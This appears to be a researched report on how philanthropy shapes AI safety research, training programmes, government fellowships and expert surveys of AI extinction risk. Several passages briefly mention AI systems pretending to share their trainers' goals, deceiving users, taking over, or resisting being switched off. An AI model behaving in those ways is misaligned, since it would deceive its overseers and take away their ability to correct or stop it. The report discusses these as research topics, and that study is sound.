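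Philanthropists usually stop paying at this point. More than 200 alumni work at places including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. AI companies and governments now pay many of them and choose whom to hire, so donors have much more say over who gets trained than over who gets a permanent job. At least two of the early alumni worked at Anthropic on pretraining, which makes models more capable.

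### A close-knit field

In a study of the field's culture, Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold it together: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer can discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from people who take the danger seriously, read the community's forecasts, and then publish research that other members will read and fund.

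The study helps explain how ideas and people circulate and how they reach companies, universities and governments. It cannot show how many researchers follow this path or what they would otherwise believe. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study parallel groups in depth, such as AI ethics researchers, who work on discrimination, accountability and other present harms. Economists and physicists also have their own conferences, job markets and shared assumptions, so a close-knit culture does not by itself make a field's conclusions wrong.

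In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson criticised AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff trace this partly to the rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the LessWrong forum. Its members prefer systematic, quantitative reasoning and value openness to inconvenient truths. That openness should help dissenters get a hearing, provided they argue in the accepted style. People trained in law, history or sociology may never get a hearing, and their absence would have little to do with their estimates of risk.

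Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one part of this isolation. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of the collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about 51% if authors who worked only on safety and authors who worked only on ethics had chosen partners at random from the combined group.

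A few researchers connect the two camps. 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that were within a single camp rose to about 90%.

But the two fields overlap more than the headline result suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both. Ethics researchers were also nearly as likely as safety researchers to collaborate within their own field (68% against 74%), although the donors discussed here mostly fund safety. This similarity makes it less likely that philanthropy caused the separation, and people tend to write with colleagues who share their methods anyway. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, which are a large part of the safety literature. LessWrong posts, for example, were the most common kind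 of publication among MATS's early alumni. Including preprints and forum posts might make the separation look wider.

Isolation does more harm when outsiders don't check the results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, so the researchers were open about their doubts. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers alone. If the sample was representative, independent checks probably appear in fewer than about 28% of such papers.

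### Who decides on the grants

In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time. Manifund expects philanthropists to give $1.85 billion that year, which would average about $31 million to $62 million for each of these grantmakers to direct. A blind spot shared by so few people could affect the whole field.

Many AI safety grantmakers have had similar careers, which might typically include some AI safety research, a job at an effective altruist organisation and then a post at a funder. In 2025, as far as public profiles showed, nobody on the AI safety staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund had previously made grants at a mainstream foundation. The funders reportedly judged most AI governance proposals without a written scoring system, so a grantmaker could mark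 down an argument because of its conclusion without noticing.

Berger writes in his letter that for many of Coefficient's best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less create the organisation. People naturally recruit those they know or know of. Social ties are also close, and Berger discloses in the same letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. He also warns his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" in a plan the funder has already made.

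A funder can select for belief without excluding anyone. Coefficient Giving's call for founders, *Project Tailwind* (September 2026), opens with the statement that the world is not ready for transformative AI. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could apply but would have little reason to, so the applicants can tilt toward people who already share the funder's concern.

The people who choose grants disagree about the size of the risk, however. In 2023, the Open Philanthropy employees who judged an essay contest disclosed their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI, assuming that human-level AI arrived by 2070. The estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50% (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The panel included staff from global health as well as the team concerned with the long-term future. The range makes it hard to say that the panel held a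 single view, but none of its members thought the risk negligible.

Grantmakers' shared tastes may influence what researchers study more than how worried they are. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and the grantmakers around them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers. Hendrycks is himself worried about AI, and his criticism would hold whether the funded researchers' estimates of AI risk were too high or too low.

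Much of the technical work is useful even to people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction. Companies that want reliable products and governments that fear losing control of AI both need to know whether a model deceives its users. Coefficient says it backs work that would be good "across many different futures", which makes it easier for sceptics to accept its money in good conscience. The work's broad usefulness doesn't settle who will advise a government on lifting a ban, because officials would want the researchers' judgement about the risk as well as their test results.

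### Paying people to disagree

Open Philanthropy's essay contest is the best evidence that the largest funder has sought out disagreement. It offered $225,000 for essays on when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Two-thirds of each score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts.

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument that AI would suddenly become far more capable and much harder to control, as humans supposedly did compared with their ancestors.

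David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that the chance of AI systems pretending to share their trainers' goals was below 1% by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each received $25,000, Cohen for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe and Bates for analysing how uncertainty affects estimates of the risk.

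When a reader asked whether the funder was now less worried, Schukraft replied that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much. He added that he was not surprised the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the contest was meant to find the best challenges. A critic could say the funder paid for dissent and then ignored it, but good arguments often move people only a little. Several readers also found serious faults in the winning essays, and the judges did not endorse every essay they chose.

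The contest was also small. It and a separate $75,000 prize cost $300,000 in total, about 0.2% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety the following year. Even a large contest would do little to keep sceptics in the field, because a prize pays for a finished essay and not, like a fellowship or salary, for years of further work.

The separate prize is better evidence of how the funder treats disagreement. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts debated existential risks. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but considered the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. Coefficient was still the institute's main funder in 2026. A funder that punished unwelcome results would probably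 have dropped the institute. But the institute studies forecasts and doesn't campaign for scepticism, so this is weaker evidence about how the funder would treat a grantee who publicly concluded that AI was safe.

### Does training change what people believe?

There appears to be no published data comparing participants' estimates of AI risk before and after training programmes. MATS has surveyed its alumni about jobs, publications, skills and contacts, but its survey reports don't include this comparison.

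Comments from MATS alumni suggest that the programme itself probably changes fellows' views. One wrote that the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another doubted they would be as committed to a career in the field without the community they had found. When asked about each part of the programme, 82% of survey respondents rated their peers as the most valuable part or a significant share of the value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. The curriculum has also taught fellows to identify threat models, meaning specific accounts of how AI could cause harm. Living and working for months among worried people probably makes some fellows more worried, though learning the details could make others less so. One alumnus came away feeling out of place in the community and less interested in it, and people like that may be less likely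 to answer surveys.

Berger's change of mind shows how hard it is to separate the influence of evidence from that of colleagues. He spent most of his time at Coefficient on global health and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected rapid progress had been much more accurate than he had. He cites measurements of what AI systems can do, which anyone can check. But he had also worked alongside those colleagues for years, and an outsider can't tell how he would have read the same measurements elsewhere.

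MATS could find out more at little cost by asking all finalists to estimate the risk before they learn whether they have a place, and again a year later. For the summer 2026 cohort, the 63 people on the waiting list were nearly as strong as the 126 who received offers, so those who never got a place would make a good comparison group. If individual estimates typically moved by about 15 percentage points over the year and everyone replied, a comparison of this size would probably detect an average effect of six or seven points. Detecting smaller effects would require several cohorts.

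## Policy fellowships and advisers in government

Researchers' opinions can affect a ban on superintelligence only if officials hear them, and philanthropists have also paid to make that happen. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped create, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays their salaries while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. People with philanthropic backing have reached important offices and helped write important policies, but few of those policies lasted.

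### How Horizon trains and places fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, saw the need for it in 2019 while hiring staff for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people who understood AI often had no policy experience, so it was safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. After the first round, Zwetsloot turned the fellowship into a separate organisation.

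Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the programme for fellows who start work in 2027:

1. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but need no policy experience.
2. From January to March, those who succeed train part-time and remotely. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.
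3. In April and May, they approach the offices where they would like to work. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers.
4. Horizon pays them during the placement, and the host office directs their work. Placements last a year, or six months for junior fellows, with the possibility of a second term.

Horizon pays its fellows $130,000 a year and its junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, $78,000. A new senior grade pays at least $190,000, and its fellows will mostly lead teams or advise senior decision-makers. Horizon also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced professionals to federal offices for a year (fundsforNGOs, *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)*, 2026).

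According to Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, more than 80 fellows have taken up full-time placements since 2022, and Horizon planned to add 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. An earlier evaluation, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share at 100%, but few fellows had finished by then.

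Both figures include jobs at think tanks, so the share who stay in government is probably lower. Of the 15 people in the first group, ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to executive agencies and two to Congress (Open Philanthropy, 2022). If Horizon keeps placing 35 people a year and 90% of them stay in policy, it will add about 30 people a year to a fairly small profession.

### Who pays, and under what law

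The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). The Act is meant to help the government fill jobs that need special skills by borrowing people from universities and think tanks. Their home institutions usually keep paying them.

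A donor does not always bear the cost. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, used the Act while he worked in the Biden White House to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan but the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan, whereas Horizon pays for its own fellows.

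Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the cost of running the programme. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show a further $30.1 million in grants to Horizon itself between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. About 59% came through donor-advised funds, which hold money for individual donors and need not name them, so the couple's share could be higher.

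Horizon takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it turns away donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule should stop a donor from buying support for a particular bill, but it would not exclude one who wanted more officials to take catastrophic risks seriously, which is closer to what the critics allege.

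### The offices Politico named

Politico's October article reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The three were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation. A fellow who had come straight from OpenAI did similar work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

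The offices played down the fellows' influence. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Any office would give such answers, but a fellow on a one-year placement does have less power than the staff who decide what reaches the senator.

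Zwetsloot said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagreed about them. The early programme came closer to screening than this suggests. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy looked for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or with relevant expertise, and asked for a statement of motivation. Politico also found an August 2022 document inviting candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the wording about shared interests.

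As at MATS, selecting for interest in catastrophic risks probably favours people who think them likely. Nobody appears to have surveyed the fellows, but a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that their opinions varied widely. The Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

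Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" even before Horizon became independent. The 2021 call gave Open Philanthropy a larger formal role, since it would pay some fellows directly and had to agree to any renewal. Both accounts could be true if Zwetsloot, who ran the programme as a consultant, made the decisions on the funder's behalf.

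No matter who arranged the matches, a donor could not force a fellow on an unwilling senator, because the fellow and the office both had to agree. Funding has more influence over which candidates an office meets than over which one it accepts. Offices short of technical staff are also unlikely to be choosy about free help. In 2019, 100 congressional offices wanted one of 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), according to the same call.

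### Conflicts of interest and older fellowships

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

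Levine called it "misguided" to think that the funder or its grantees wanted to make money. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic stake into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. The pledge and transfer are fairly good evidence against personal greed, though the charity will have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

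Under Stretton's rule, Open Philanthropy would have had a conflict of interest even if Moskovitz had never bought a share, because it had strong opinions about AI policy and funded people who worked on it. Horizon says in its defence that it takes no policy positions and lets the fellows' hosts direct their work.

But Stretton's rule would also disqualify many fellowships that few people object to. Scientific and professional societies have long paid for experts in Congress. IEEE-USA's *General Information* tells engineers that they will cost a congressional office nothing, and the society has a separate fellowship on electricity grid policy, a subject in which many of its members have a professional stake. The American Political Science Association's *Prospective Fellow Resources* describes a programme whose members include scholars, journalists, federal employees and professionals with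 a range of outside sponsors. Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies also funded two AI staffers in Rounds's office, according to Politico's 2023 article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

The case for all these programmes is that Congress lacks expertise. TechCongress, which places technologists there, was founded by a former House staffer who had struggled to get technical advice before a 2013 vote on cybersecurity. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), the founder told the House committee that "personnel is policy", a saying that critics of Horizon could cite just as fairly.

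Horizon differs from the older programmes mainly in how much of its support comes from one couple with a known view of AI risk. A society with thousands of members is less likely to have a single opinion on the subject. However, the older programmes are no longer a completely separate source of advice, because Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

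### The question "Is there risk?"

The most serious complaint in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* comes from an unnamed researcher on AI and biosecurity, who said that constant repetition was leading policymakers to treat existential risk from AI as likely or inevitable. In the researcher's view, Washington had skipped studies of a more basic question, "Is there risk?"

Berger, who already ran Open Philanthropy, replied that data on catastrophes is limited because they have not happened yet, and that this does not make concern about them unfounded. He added that there was real disagreement among experts and that his organisation had "no desire to paper over it". His first point is correct and explains why the researcher's question is hard to answer, but it does not show that officials had considered the question.

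Schumer's comments after a Senate forum that October support both sides. He said some people in the room thought catastrophe was "not such a worry" and others were worried, so he had heard the disagreement. But he concluded that with a danger so severe, "we can't take the risk". The funders make the same expected-value argument, which lets a politician act without settling how likely the danger is. It is also a common way to think about disasters, so Schumer need not have learned it from a fellow.

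Other politicians were unpersuaded. Representative Valerie Foushee called extinction scenarios distractions "from the world of science fiction", and Vice President Kamala Harris criticised the emphasis on existential risk at the British AI summit in November 2023. The unnamed researcher also thought frightening talk had a limited effect, because policymakers might be impressed in the first two meetings but lost interest if nobody proposed something they could do.

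The researcher asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding. This shows how powerful the funders seemed to someone who depended on them, but not that they punished dissent. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said on the record that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre denied that its work was directed towards existential threats and said it had studied large-scale biological dangers long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. If Connell is right, the money changed how some researchers presented their subject, rather than only going to those who already presented it that way.

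### RAND and President Biden's AI order

The strongest evidence of influence on policy concerns the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the US government. Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

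RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts for the executive order, particularly for the section on safety and security, according to Politico's reporting as quoted in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the letter, the order also included all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. Shortly before the signing, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action". RAND later said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, as Fox News reported. This could be true even if his colleagues helped to draft it.

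RAND said that strict rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions. But some of its employees worried that it had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023).

The timing makes it more likely that the grants went to people who already held these opinions than that the money changed their minds. In the same month as the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, sent contacts a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He is unlikely to have formed his opinions in the few weeks after the money arrived. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House, so officials might well have asked for their advice without any grant. The money probably gave them more staff and time to give it.

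### What became law

If the funded advisers had captured policy, the measures they favoured would probably have become law and been hard to reverse. The table lists the main proposals and policies with a known link to a Horizon fellow or to a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded heavily.

| Measure | Link to funded people | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises US chipmaking and research | A Horizon fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked on related policy | Became law in 2022 |
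| Limits on exports of advanced chips to China | Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was a leading architect | Biden imposed them; the Trump administration rescinded a major rule |
| Licences for advanced AI | Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow; Alstott promoted a similar plan | Congress did not pass it |
| CREATE AI Act, to give academics more computing power for AI research | Heinrich, Rounds and Young had Horizon fellows | Introduced in 2023; did not pass in that Congress |
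| Biden's executive order on AI | RAND staff supplied drafts | Signed in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act, to give US customers priority for advanced chips | Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow | In the Senate's 2025 defence bill but not in the final law |

A link in the table does not mean that a fellow wrote the measure. Banks's office, for example, did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had worked on the GAIN AI Act. Two of the six measures would also have helped AI research, which a lobby of pessimists would be unlikely to want.

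The one clear success in Congress, the CHIPS Act, had strong support from people who wanted to bring chipmaking back to America. Politicians worried about China's military backed export limits, which lasted longer than the reporting rules in Biden's order. Licensing had fewer such allies and made no progress. Funded advisers seem to have succeeded most where a more powerful group already wanted much the same thing, and a ban on superintelligence would need such allies too.

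Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Forlini reported that by September 2026 officials in his administration were attacking effective altruism by name. Advisers who had captured the government would not have lost so much in one election, so the strongest version of the charge, that donors control American AI policy, is very hard to sustain.

A weaker version of the claim holds up, since a small group of people with ties to Open Philanthropy did help shape policy under Biden. A later president's hostility doesn't show that their influence was slight at the time. Congress passes few laws on any subject, so a lack of legislation is only modest evidence against influence. Advisers can also affect which witnesses a committee calls and which dangers a senator worries about, neither of which would appear in the table.

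Horizon still had a route into government after the change of president. Its 2026 group is the largest yet, and the Rapid Response Fellowship was recruiting for executive branch offices in July of that year. Some officials evidently want the expertise even though their colleagues denounce the movement that helped pay for it.

The scale of the spending also makes control unlikely. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times as much. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, makes the fair objection that most corporate lobbying has nothing to do with extinction. Among staff and fellows who worked specifically on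 AI, he thought the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of effective altruists.

Representative Ted Lieu's record suggests that a security incident can matter more than either kind of money. In November 2023 a director at the Future of Life Institute urged him in person to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download. He was noncommittal, and told Politico he wasn't sure that AI posed the kind of threat such groups described. He introduced his AI Kill Switch Act only after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Years of advocacy may have prepared him to see the break-in as a warning, but they had not been enough by themselves to make him introduce the bill.

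A proper test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one. Researchers could count how often each office mentioned catastrophic risk in bills and hearings before and after the placement. The comparison group should be easy to find, since far more offices ask for fellows than receive them, at least in the older programmes.

### Britain and the next generation of regulators

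Britain may be a stronger case of influence. Politico's October article said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, though it gave no figures for people or money. The route is different there because the public body Britain created to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute, hires specialists as government employees. Donors can influence it without paying any official's salary by training people whom the state later employs, as MATS has done.

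The institute also survived when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. The ministers who chose to keep it owed the donors nothing, though a critic could take its survival as a sign that its founders' outlook has become established in government. The institute mainly produces test results, which other experts can check more easily than private advice to a senator.

Berger, who hopes that regulators will hire from funded groups, told Smith that the American and British institutes had struggled to keep staff. Companies also seek such specialists. OpenAI called on two main outside groups to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in, and one was Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving for funding.

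This matters more for lifting a ban than anything Horizon's fellows have done in Congress. A regulator judging whether superintelligence was safe would need people who could examine the most advanced systems, and many of them would work either at the companies seeking approval or at funded groups. If it hired mainly from the funded groups, any tilt in the field would enter government through ordinary hiring. No donor would be paying a salary, so an ethics office would have nothing to object to. Governments could reduce that dependence by training and paying more specialists themselves. Zwetsloot says he hopes that fellowships like his will eventually be unnecessary.

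## What AI researchers outside the funded groups believe

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers outside the funded groups would not rule out a catastrophe either, but would typically give it much lower odds than safety specialists do. Few would name extinction as their main worry.

### What the large surveys found

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) is the newest large survey, though its responses date from June and July 2024. The team, based at University College London, invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3% of those invited. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

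The survey team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Just 3.4% of answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own summary, calls the results "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

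The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the team drew its categories. Other categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. The question also measures priority rather than likelihood. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and is certain to spread misinformation could reasonably name either.

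The best source for researchers' probability estimates is still a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for taking part. They received replies from 2,778 people, or 15% of those they reached.

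Every respondent had to estimate the chance that human-level AI, if it arrived, would have "extremely bad" effects such as extinction. Each also received one of three more specific questions, chosen at random. The main one was how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
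|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, so critics of those donors have good reason to examine it closely. But few of the respondents can have been AI risk specialists, since only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Even if all of that group depended on EA-aligned donors and put the risk at 10% or more, about 41% of the other respondents would still have given an estimate that high.

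The surveys also show little sign that donors' money raised estimates of AI risk across the wider field. Philanthropic spending on AI safety grew greatly between 2016 and 2023, yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in Grace and colleagues' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. However, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Donors may have contributed to that rise, but so may seven years of progress in AI.

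In other surveys, AI researchers are both hopeful and uneasy about AI. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, and the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits, and classed 41% as seeing high levels of both. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

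All of these answers predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 respondents as its human comparison. Researchers may now be either more or less worried than they were when surveyed.

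### What can distort the answers

Most of the people the survey teams contacted never replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

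In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the 47% in the table to roughly 40%. People who never opened the survey could have a larger effect. If researchers with estimates below 10% were half as likely to take part as the others, the true share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 31%.

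AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. The median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought, who are unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI. Researchers educated in Asia were less likely than others to reply but gave a higher median, 10%, so their lower response rate probably lowered the results slightly.

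The London survey is more exposed to this problem. Its response rate was lower, and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys because the consent box was not ticked. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The wording of the question also affects the answers, as the table shows. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, twice that of people asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions and the groups were large, so the wording probably caused most of the difference. Mentioning a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The 5% figure is therefore not a precise measurement of expert opinion.

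Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect among college graduates. They gave some participants the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who got an ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point is persuasive, but testing the "1 in X" question, with its examples, on AI researchers would provide better evidence than either argument.

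Averages can mislead even when everyone answers carefully. The mean answer to the main extinction question was 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. If a tenth of respondents raised their estimates from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise by four percentage points and the median would not change. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show how large the worried minority is. Campaigners can quote the mean to alarm people or the London survey's 3% to reassure them.

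Few respondents had thought hard about the subject, which makes their numbers less informative. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents contradicted themselves about timing, giving even odds that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Their estimates of extinction risk deserve no more trust than these dates. The survey can still show that ordinary AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, because that conclusion requires much less accuracy than a forecast.

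Donors could also affect a survey by influencing the choice of questions. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please funders because money for such work is easy to find, and that it spent much of its budget on paying respondents to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely. But a group that worries about extinction will ask about it, and Dietterich is right that the topic itself can suggest that the danger is serious. The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, argues instead that AI safety has put speculative dangers ahead of more immediate ones, and it chose a question that lets respondents ignore extinction altogether. The two teams could learn more by asking the same people both questions.

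### Safety specialists and everyone else

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates than the researchers in these surveys. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question differed slightly from the 2023 one and was asked more than two years later, but this seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in the medians. A government that consulted only such people would hear a much more pessimistic view than that of the profession as a whole.

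A gap like this can arise without grants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of the 2023 question before a public event about AI and extinction. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16%. Changes in the question and the date explain part of the difference, but so does self-selection, because people who attend an event about extinction are mostly those who already take it seriously.

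For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The sample also included fellows of ERA, a Cambridge programme for AI safety researchers, which paid for the study. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and did not give probabilities.

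| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
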